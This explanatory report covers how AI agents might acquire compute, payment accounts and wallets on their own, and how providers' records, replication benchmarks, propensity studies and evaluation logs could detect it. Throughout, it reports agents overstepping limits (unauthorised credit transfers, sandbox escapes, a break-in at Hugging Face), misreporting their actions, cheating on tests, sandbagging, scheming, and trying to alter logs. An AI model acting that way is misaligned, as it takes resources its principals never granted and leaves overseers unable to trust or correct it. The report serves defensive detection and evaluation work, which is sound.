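# Compute provisioning and payment actions as signs that an AI agent is acquiring resources on its own

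## Why acquiring resources leaves records

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. It runs commands, fills in web forms and calls other programs, reading the results before it chooses its next action. It normally acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, that supplies the computer and pays the bills. Resource acquisition means gaining control of compute (processing power), money, accounts or human labour. Researchers who worry about AI systems running outside human control pay attention to it because an agent that left its principal's machines would have to replace everything the principal had supplied.

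Most purchases by agents are innocent. A principal may tell an agent to rent a server or pay for a data service, and a purchase within that authority is called a delegated purchase. The warning signs are actions of this kind taken without authority, such as opening a cloud account, starting a machine with GPUs (the chips that run large AI models), creating a cryptocurrency wallet, passing an identity check, or hiring a person.

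### What an agent needs in order to run

A language model on its own only produces text. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built agents by connecting a model to a second program, called the scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, carries out the action the model selects, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. An agent that runs independently needs a computer to run this loop and access to the model.

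An AI agent can run a copy of its model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on hardware it controls, or it can send each step of its reasoning over the internet to a company that hosts the model. Running the weights itself takes much more hardware. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, and one of them put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen GPUs, with seventy-two or more for some designs. An agent that calls a hosted model can run from an ordinary laptop, but the hosting company logs its calls.

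Either way the need for compute never ends. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, compares compute to food and adds a difference: an agent with more of it can run more copies, reason for longer and remember more, while an agent cut off from it stops. Compute also costs money every day. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate upwards of 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, at a cost of about 75 dollars, which comes to some 27,000 dollars a year. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down the condition an agent must meet to pay its own way over any chosen period:

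expected revenue ≥ model calls + paid tools + cloud servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Every item on the right except the last is a payment to someone else, and the last, failed attempts, makes those payments larger. A self-supporting agent therefore has suppliers, and they keep records of what it pays them.

### The usual chain

An agent that pays for a machine in the ordinary way goes through roughly five steps. The fourth is called provisioning, which means creating or renting a computing resource from a provider. A single rented virtual machine is called an instance.

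| Step | Who is on the other side | What that party's record typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email host, phone carrier, sometimes an identity-checking firm | Address or number, time of sign-up, any documents submitted |
| Payment method | Bank or card issuer; for a wallet, a blockchain network | The named account holder, or a public list of transfers between addresses |
| Account | Cloud company or model host | Contact details, verification steps, the linked payment method |
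| Instance | Cloud company | Which machine, when, and which credential made the request |
| Continued payment | The provider's billing department and its payment company | Usage, invoices, charges that succeeded or failed |

The steps in acquiring resources overlap in practice. *RepliBench*, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a test in which an agent must sign up for an Amazon Web Services account, with simulated verification by email and text message. In a real sign-up, Amazon, the email provider and the phone company would each receive some information before the agent had rented anything. Where money is involved, there may also be a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a firm verifies that a customer is a real, identified person or company.

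Wallets are the exception in the table because they leave no outside record until funds move. A wallet is a set of cryptographic keys for funds on a blockchain. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the keys controls the funds, with no verified human identity behind them. Software can generate the keys on its own machine without anyone's approval, and the only trace at that point is local, in the agent's files or in the transcript of its actions.

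Renting a cloud instance leaves the most useful record for an investigator. Cloud companies keep audit logs of who made each request, when, and with which credential. The credential leads to an account, and the account to a payment method. An agent that calls a hosted model and needs only a small server will leave few records with the cloud company and many with the model host. A single purchase can go unnoticed, but to keep running, an agent has to keep paying the same provider, and each renewal gives that provider another chance to examine the account.

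### Why the other party's record helps

It is hard for an investigator to establish what an agent is trying to do. One security researcher told Bollinger and colleagues that nobody can detect goals, only behaviour, and an AI safety researcher doubted that science had yet shown whether current systems have goals in the human sense. The agent's own account is some help. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to record their activities in more detail than any human employee would, but warns that an agent's "internal monologues" may not match how it really operates.

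METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so reading it was likely to work as a form of monitoring. But a bank or cloud company never sees that reasoning. It is available to whoever runs the agent, and if the agent is outside its principal's control, no principal is reading it.

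A purchase is relatively easy to work with as evidence because it has a time, an amount and an account, and it either happened or did not. The provider is a separate organisation and holds its own billing data, so an agent with full control of its own machine could delete its local files without changing that data. The provider keeps these records to bill customers and catch fraud, whether or not it cares about AI safety. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes the similar point that companies whose tools agents use may have strong reasons of their own to log how agents behave, for instance to prevent abuse.

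The same record identifies a customer but doesn't show whether that customer is a person, an agent with permission or an agent without it. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and humans, who increasingly use the same devices and interfaces, and recommended watching agents exactly as one would watch a human suspect. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes an identifier that agents would attach to significant actions such as purchases or large requests for compute, but it would help only where agents carry one. The base rate, the share of observed cases that are truly of the kind sought, must also be very low, because ordinary customers open accounts and start machines all day.

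The records are also scattered and mostly private. The email host sees a sign-up, the card issuer sees a charge, and the cloud company sees an instance, but usually no one sees all three. Bollinger and colleagues sort the traces that agents leave into three tiers: open to anyone, visible to those who run a platform or network, and closed to everyone without internal or legal access. They found cloud billing hard to trace from outside unless something leaked. Some business customers can have their model host keep no log of inputs and outputs, although the host still has to count the usage it charges for. So although these actions leave records, often only the counterparty can check them.

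### Two shortcuts

The chain assumes that the agent pays. Bollinger and colleagues caution against taking that for granted, and there are two ways around it.

An agent can use someone else's resources by breaking into a machine or using a stolen credential. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post by a researcher at the team that ran the 2023 tests, describes how an agent able to exploit known software flaws might take over poorly managed data centres and get compute without paying. In that case there is no new customer, no new card and no identity check. If the agent starts an instance with a stolen credential, the request is recorded in the victim's audit log and the cost appears on the victim's bill. If it moves into a machine that is already running, there is no such log entry, and the victim has to notice the extra load or unusual network traffic.

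An agent can also repurpose resources its principal already gave it, in which case an outsider may see no acquisition. Bollinger and colleagues outline a case inside an AI laboratory in which an agent obtains more compute by filing requests that look legitimate. They note that an authorised agent skips whole stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that many security teams use, because it does not need to break in or build its own infrastructure. The usual payer gets a bill for what looks like ordinary work. A defender therefore has to know what the agent was authorised to do with the resources to judge whether it misused them.

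This second shortcut is a current concern inside AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust, and it expected robustness to grow substantially in the following months. Because these agents already run on their company's machines, they could start a rogue deployment there without buying anything, and a search of payment records would miss it.

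An agent that starts with the resources it was given may later seek a second compute provider or its own wallet. It then has counterparties that can record its transactions.

### Where the idea came from

Interest in these particular actions goes back to early 2023 and the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. The team, then known as ARC Evals and now as METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and published METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) in March of that year. The fuller report that followed, by Kinniment and colleagues, gave the concern a name, "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

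- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into more compute;
- set itself up on fresh machines, weights and scaffolding included, and improve its own workings;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the system would have nothing to escape from. When it announced the report, ARC Evals said the aim was to find early warning signs, because the damage from agents that kept gathering resources and copying themselves could be hard to predict or limit.

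The tests measured what a model can do when asked (capability), not what it tends to do unasked (propensity). When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, the human overseers edited its answer so that the run could continue. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. The tasks have remained more useful than the results because they turned an abstract worry into steps that an evaluator can observe, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, configuring a rented server, and installing a model on it.

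The later post on ARA makes the threshold more concrete. It describes an agent in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffolding, and some money. To qualify, the agent must earn more than its upkeep costs, buy compute with the surplus, install itself there, cope with reasonable changes in the world, and give each copy about the same resources it started with. The tasks that almost any such agent should manage include opening an email account, opening a cloud account and creating a wallet. The author considered success at all of these far from sufficient.

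### Why acquisition is not yet replication

AISI divides replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy running on new compute, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping access to the new compute and staying out of human control. Renting and paying for a machine counts as obtaining resources. An agent could do that and still have no weights to put on the machine. An agent that relies on a hosted model needs only its scaffolding, its memory and a working account, not the weights, but the model host can end every copy by closing the accounts they use.

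Qu and colleagues separate the stages in a similar way. At their second level, an agent holds funds and covers its costs but still depends on one host or one account protected by an identity check. Whoever shuts down that instance can disable the agent, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent can also start new instances and move its keys and memory into them without help, but it lasts only if new copies appear faster than defenders remove them.

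*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually indistinguishable from acquiring resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. This is true of some suppliers, but others require a named customer, and an agent can't get past their sign-up page with cryptocurrency alone.

An agent may also acquire resources for reasons unrelated to replication, such as starting a larger machine than its principal allowed because the job is slow. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their bounds to finish or appear to finish. Its examples include using resources the agent was not meant to have and breaking out of a sandbox, the closed computing environment in which an agent is tested. METR knew of no agents taking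 egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. On that evidence, an unauthorised instance is more likely to come from an agent taking a shortcut on a task than from one preparing to copy itself, but the provider's records could look the same in both cases.

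## What the tests measure and what models achieve

Before deployment, researchers can test whether an agent can open an account or rent a machine on its own. The most detailed public test is RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2025. Its results show which steps towards acquiring resources a model can complete and which ones stop it, so they suggest where people monitoring agents should expect to find attempts.

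To build the benchmark, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an accident and works backwards to everything that must go wrong first. AISI started from an agent copying itself across the internet and worked backwards to the four capabilities already described, which became the benchmark's domains. It then divided these into pieces small enough to test, producing 20 task families, or groups of related tasks with easier and harder variants. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

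Outside the resource domain, an agent may have to copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures, or set up a copy of itself that can then set up another. The resource tasks are more ordinary, and company staff do many of them every week.

### The resource tasks

| What the agent has to do | What AISI reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sign up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification | Strong ability to find its way around compute providers' websites |
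| Choose an instance of a suitable size and start it | Strong |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet and send a transaction | Strong on cryptocurrency transactions |
| Persuade simulated people to hand over money | Some success |
| Pass a simple KYC check as an invented person | No model passed |

AISI found that models did best where the interface was well defined. This makes sense because a page for starting an instance lists its options and returns an error when something is missing, so an agent can read the error and try again. A conversation with a potential donor gives much less feedback of that kind.

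The KYC task required models to fabricate a photograph of a person and a matching identity document, and most of the documents were crude. AISI concluded that agents would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because image generators had got better since the test runs. The total failure therefore applies to models from early 2025, and a bank would be unwise to rely on it now. AISI's checker was also simple, so passing or failing it doesn't directly show how a model would do on a commercial identity check.

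Together, the 2025 results suggest that an agent acting alone would get further with cloud companies and blockchains than with banks. If that is still true, a cloud provider is more likely than a card issuer to have a record of a step the agent completed.

### Reading a pass@10 score

AISI tested seven frontier models on the benchmark. The best model's pass@10 score (the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts) was above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants.

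Pass@10 is the probability that a model solves a task at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt fails all ten with probability 0.93^10, or about 48%. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is therefore about 52%, which is above the 50% threshold. At 20% per attempt, pass@10 is 89%, and at 60% it is above 99.9%.

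The calculation treats every task in a family as equally hard. If a model instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@10 for the family is still 50%, but so is its success rate on a single attempt. A pass@10 of 50% is therefore compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

Pass@10 is a sensible measure of danger when failures have no consequences and one success is enough. This is roughly true for an agent guessing at the configuration of its own server. But when an agent deals with an outside company, the company receives its failed attempts too. An agent with a 7% success rate fails about 13 times, on average, before it first succeeds. If one provider received most of those attempts, it would see a run of abandoned sign-ups or declined payments, which may be easier to notice than the successful purchase at the end.

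### From the first tests to 2026

The Alignment Research Center's 2023 tests came before any of this, and their agents struggled with steps that later models completed easily. Besides the wallet and server tasks already mentioned, agents had to place a phone call through an online calling service. Kinniment and colleagues noticed that agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, so for most tasks the testers gave them working credentials to see how they did on later steps. In one run, an agent tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies using a placeholder address instead of the email account it had. A security check deterred it at the first company, and it got stuck clicking the wrong element on the second company's site.

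Google tested its own models on tasks of this kind later that year. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, found that agents were not close to succeeding on most of them.

Google DeepMind then published its own "self-proliferation" tasks in 2024. AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the documentation for an open-source version, lists ten. Four of them concern an agent's basic equipment or income: setting up an email account, installing a model on a virtual machine, operating a Bitcoin wallet, and building a product. Others test skills that would help an agent improve itself, such as making a model run more efficiently. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about DeepMind's work, Phuong (2024) explained that the product had to be one people would pay for. Another task was to edit a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations on the agent's behalf. Phuong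 thought a self-sustaining AI of this kind was perhaps one of the less likely threats on DeepMind's list.

DeepMind's tests also attempted to measure partial progress. A long task scored only as pass or fail gives zero after zero and then, perhaps suddenly, a success, which is poor warning. Phuong described three ways around this:

- split the task into milestones and estimate the chance of completing the whole from the results on the parts;
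- let a human expert pick the best of several next steps that the model proposes;
- record a human solving the task and calculate how probable the model finds each of the human's actions.

Together these give an estimate of how much help a model needs, in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so an expert who picks one proposal out of eight supplies at most three bits. Phuong hoped the number of bits needed would fall fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so that researchers could forecast when it would reach zero.

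OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's safety testing, shows why it is useful to measure partial progress. It covers several tasks on self-exfiltration, self-improvement and resource acquisition. In one of them, the agent had access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and had to load an open model there and make it available to other programs. GPT-4o completed some of the substeps but scored 0% on the full task over 100 trials. That score doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a model that truly succeeds 3% of the time would fail 100 similar trials in a row about one time in twenty.

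Scores then rose quickly. AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models over time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These success rates can't be compared with the pass@10 results. AISI describes the 11 evaluations as covering weights, compute, replication and persistence, but does not mention money, so the rise may have little to do with KYC checks or persuasion.

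AISI's results by domain from the third quarter of 2025 are uneven in the same way as those of the original test. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to replicate onto the compute and keep access to it. An agent with those abilities would tend to manage signing up for a service and renting an instance, but fail at the later steps.

Public scores for newer models are scarce. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmarks of this type, lists 68% as the leading RepliBench score, achieved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The site had gone 13 months without an update. Developers' system cards help only indirectly. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI grades cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but has no separate category for resource acquisition.

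The later stages appear to have become easier. In the controlled tests of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models copied themselves from machine to machine when told to. Because agents have improved so much at long computing tasks in general since 2025, the RepliBench figures are best read as a minimum for late-2026 models.

### What a simulated test leaves out

RepliBench simulates outside services, such as cloud providers and payment processors, wherever it can, which keeps test agents from bothering real companies. A simulated sign-up page tests whether the agent can complete the form, but a real provider can still reject a customer who completes it correctly. AISI therefore describes the tasks as simplified versions of real actions and does not treat success on them as a guarantee of success outside the tests.

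In the open version of DeepMind's tasks, agents have unrestricted access to the web, and a human approves every step. According to AISI's documentation, approval is required because an agent might send spam, download something malicious or delete files irreversibly. Real websites make the test more realistic, but they change from month to month, so two models tested a year apart may not have faced the same task.

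RepliBench also tests components one at a time. AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, while a model that can do them all may still fail to put them together. The tests can therefore support an inability-based safety case, which argues that a system is safe because it lacks a necessary skill, but passing them all is weaker evidence that a model can replicate. For example, an agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, and one try at each, would complete all four with probability 0.6^4, or about 13%. Retries would raise that figure, and a provider that closed the account halfway through would lower it.

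This limitation matters less for detection than for judging the risk of replication. An agent that signs up for a cloud account without permission and then fails at everything afterwards has still acquired a resource and left a record with the provider. The scores on single components are therefore the relevant ones for detection.

During the tests, AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, stop early despite instructions, or skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. All of these count as failures, though the model may well have had the skill. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems, especially for tasks such as fabricating an identity document, where a model has an obvious ethical reason to hold back.

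A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests to look for models doing it unprompted. The monitor found no transcript in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is moderately good evidence that the models of 2025 did not sandbag unprompted, but it depends on models writing such intentions down, and AISI acknowledges that its monitors could miss other kinds of sandbagging.

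Models can raise their scores by cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The study did not use resource tasks, but an agent might cheat on those too, for example by producing the file that the scorer looks for without renting the required instance. To find out whether a model can provision compute, an evaluator has to read the log as well as the score.

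### Why a pass is not evidence of intent

In a RepliBench task, the evaluator tells the agent what to do, so an agent that opens a cloud account when instructed has made the equivalent of a delegated purchase. Passing shows that the agent understood the instruction and had the skill to carry it out, but not whether it would open an account unasked. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would spontaneously attempt to replicate.

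In the 2023 tests, overseers edited out the agent's refusals. In one extreme case, Kinniment and colleagues told an agent to steal a student's university password with a deceptive email (the student had agreed to take part), and it refused ten times, at about 6% of its actions. The edited transcript makes the agent look willing to do this, although its refusals are evidence that it was not.

AISI has nonetheless suggested that a lack of ability may be the main thing keeping agents from replicating in the wild. Its RepliBench announcement cited experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control. In some of those experiments, though, the experimenters had given the models goals, so how much the results show about inclination depends on how much those goals contributed to the behavior. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested this by switching such factors on and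 off. Rates of scheming (covertly working against the principal) rose sharply when the prompt contained an explicit long-term goal, to 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for OpenAI's o1. Adding pressure as well made little further difference. Some scheming also occurred with no goal and no pressure.

Researchers can measure an agent's propensity to acquire resources by giving it an ordinary task that it could finish either within the rules or by taking something it has no right to. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven such tasks. In one, the agent must submit a GPU training job before a deadline. It can request priority through the proper channel or submit the job under another account with a higher quota. In another, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short, and the agent could move credits from another team without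 the finance department's approval. In each task, the agent comes across the shortcut in the files and tools of its environment, and the prompt never mentions it.

Ten models did each job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The reported differences between versions imply that 18 of those runs came from the two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut, which leaves 68 of 1,260 runs (5.4%) in the six versions where the rules forbade it or were vague.

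Models varied widely around this average. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Ability does not explain the difference, because agents across all ten models finished 98.9% of the jobs when the official route was open. The rate also depended on the job. Three jobs, including the budget job, produced 73 of the 86 cases, and four others, including the GPU job, produced the other 13.

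Blocking the official route had the largest effect on how often agents took the shortcut. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Telling the agent that success was critical changed nothing. In one blocked run of the budget job, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

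Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the transcripts. In 83 of the 86 cases the shortcut served the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. This suggests that someone judging an alert should check what happened just before an unexpected purchase or transfer. A rejected quota request followed by a job under a different account fits this pattern well. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, and Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, but the statements show why an investigator should check the finance department's records.

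Other tests put much more pressure on the agent and get much higher rates. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure what a model "would do" if it had dangerous abilities, which it supplies as simulated tools. The benchmark includes 35 scenarios on acquiring and managing resources. The agent has two tools that supposedly achieve the same result, but the instructions forbid one and describe the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error. The agent then receives messages that increase the pressure, for example about deadlines or shortages. Across all the benchmark's domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% for choosing the forbidden tool under pressure.

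That figure is hard to apply to real use because only the forbidden tool can finish the task in the scenario. The effect of the tool's name is perhaps more useful to someone monitoring agents. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the forbidden tool 15.8% of the time when its name sounded harmful and 59.3% when the name sounded innocuous, although the tool and the warnings were otherwise identical. Commands for starting an instance or adding a payment method already have innocuous names, so a model that relies on alarming words to recognise forbidden actions may be less careful about acquiring resources than about malware.

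Elstner summarises experiments published with Hopman and colleagues in March 2026, which used realistic settings where agents had opportunities to acquire resources and preserve themselves. The rate of scheming was close to zero, with a maximum of 3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts written to encourage the agent to pursue its own goals could raise the rate a great deal, but wording taken from real agent products rarely did.

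These results are less contradictory than they look. Rates are high in tests that give the model a strong goal or block the permitted route, and low in tests that do neither. Anyone monitoring agents should therefore be wary of any single figure for how often a model acquires resources without permission, and should expect more attempts where quotas are tight and approvals are slow. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity, so a high RepliBench score doesn't show how often a model will make such attempts.

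Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of ability, because a model that suspects a test can behave well and be recorded as having a low propensity. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and adjust their behaviour. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned the possibility of a test, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on a different kind of test, a behavioural audit, in which the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

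Records of real use avoid part of this problem, since most of the work in them is not a test. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for one of its agents. The company said that most of the incidents flagged so far came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively, rather than from agents deliberately acting against it. The company was describing its own product, and the account gives no separate figure for compute or payments. Still, it agrees with the better controlled experiments, in which agents that took resources without permission were usually trying to finish their assigned task.

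## Recording actions in an evaluation and judging them

To tell whether an agent had permission to start an unexpected cloud instance during a test, an evaluator needs a full record of what the agent did and a statement, written before the run, of what it was allowed to buy, open or use.

### Writing down the limits before the run

For a test that involves acquiring resources, the statement should cover at least:

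- the accounts and credentials the agent may use, and who owns them;
- the resources it may create, with limits on number, size, cost and running time;
- the providers it may contact, and whether they are simulated or real;
- what should happen to each resource when the task ends;
- how reviewers will treat anything the list leaves out.

Software permissions can't replace a written statement of what an agent was assigned to do. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied pairs of agents working on shared infrastructure. Each agent had a written delegation record naming its own resources, but its account could also change the other agent's. Kanchi argues that this gap is normal because companies set permissions by role and rarely change them, but assign tasks hourly. A violation is any action that changes something and that the system permits but the instructions don't assign.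 Kanchi's detector determines ownership from the delegation record, not from resource names, and doesn't try to infer intent.

A spending limit is not enough either, so the statement also has to limit how many resources the agent may hold and what each may do. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine a task that allows 20 dollars for one isolated, read-only instance. The payment, the amount and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the provider has returned an administrator credential that can reach outside networks. In another of their examples, an agent limited to one worker enrols four under four aliases, and stays within budget because the workers are free.

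Deciding how much of the statement the agent should see is harder. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses two documents for each of its 30 security tasks. The agent reads a scope written in ordinary language, with rules such as not creating a new account. The graders use a more detailed rubric that lists forbidden systems, identities and operations, along with the exceptions. The rubric also links each prohibition to the wording the agent saw, so that the agent isn't marked down for a rule only the graders knew.

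Stating the limits also changes how agents behave. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmless chores, such as tidying a directory, with and without a passage setting out what the user had consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without the passage and in none of the matching runs with it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a similar result from AISI's simulated security tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which violations fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope. Evaluators should report whether they stated the limits, because a test that states them measures whether an agent obeys them rather than whether it can work them out.

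The evaluator also has to check that the agent can finish the task within the limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. The agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

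*ScopeBench* deliberately makes its tasks impossible, and Caldwell and colleagues treat the resulting violation rates as an upper bound for work where a permitted route exists. An evaluator who accidentally creates an impossible task would not know to interpret the results this way. A useful precaution from the benchmark is to replay two prepared runs before accepting a task, one that breaks the rules and one that follows them, to confirm that the scorer distinguishes between them.

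### Recording what the agent does

Four kinds of record are needed, and they should overlap.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (the agent's requests to its software tools) | Full request and result, in order, with times | What the agent asked for and what it had tried before |
| Outbound requests (traffic leaving the sandbox) | Destination, time, amount of data | Whether the agent contacted anyone outside the test |
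| Credential use | Which credential, issued to which run, for which action | Which agent made the request |
| Calls to simulated providers | Request, response and the resulting state of the account | What the agent actually received |

Overlapping records are useful because any single record has gaps. Qu, Zhang and colleagues logged shell commands, but the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass the shell, so the researchers also logged each agent's internal events and compared the files before and after the run.

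The UK institute's experience shows the value of network records. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI discovered this when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time, and is now adding one.

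Each run should have its own credential, because it's unclear which run made a request when runs share one. Many workloads in OpenAI's research environment shared one credential for a server that supplied software packages. After agents used the credential to gain administrator access, OpenAI removed it from new workloads.

The simulated provider should save what it created as well as what the agent requested. Zhu and Wang point out that the same authorised request can return an instance with a narrow role or one attached to a much broader identity, and that the transaction records are identical in both cases.

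The agent must not be able to edit any of these records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see. As a safeguard, Kanchi links the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if an entry is changed later, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

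A record of exactly how the test presented the available actions is also useful. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether a list of possible actions included one on the other agent's resources, and whether the list stated what that action would achieve. Each of three models ran 52 episodes in each of the eight combinations. No agent touched the other's resources when the action was missing from the list, even though the tool for it was always available. With all three factors present, GLM-5 touched them in 18 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. A reviewer who can't see the list's wording could easily blame the model for a difference that the test setup caused.

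### Keeping the blocked attempts

An agent can break a rule and gain nothing, so *ScopeBench* counts a forbidden request as a violation even if the target returns an error. Its automatic check tests only whether the agent recovered a secret from behind the boundary, and it found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. An AI judge then read the full records of the remaining runs and found another 331 violations, which raised the estimates to between 13% and 66%.

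Failed attempts can also give early warning. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to get internet access through the package server, and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded through the same server. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, but agents found another way through, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had kept records of only the successful attempts, its record of this method would have started 18 days later.

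Some tests let forbidden actions succeed. Kanchi did this deliberately, reasoning that a test environment that blocked them would measure how well its own blocking worked. Letting the actions succeed also lets the evaluator see what the agent does with a resource after taking it, which a log of blocked requests can't show. This approach is reasonable only when the provider is simulated. Where real money or real companies are involved, the evaluator should block the request and save it.

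### Reviewing the alerts

An automated monitor can sort through thousands of runs, but a person should decide what an alert means. The judge in *ScopeBench* has to cite the tool call, the rule it broke and a short reason, so a reviewer can check each finding. The judge isn't told which model produced the run or whether the automatic check found a violation. Caldwell and colleagues calibrated it against 100 runs that people had labelled call by call. In a later audit, it caught all 36 real violations but also flagged actions that broke no rule. People reviewing alerts from a judge like this should expect to spend much of their time clearing agents that did nothing wrong.

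AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another monitor, which labels both single actions and whole runs. It can miss things, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. For published capability results, AISI staff also read transcripts by hand. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening in recent models.

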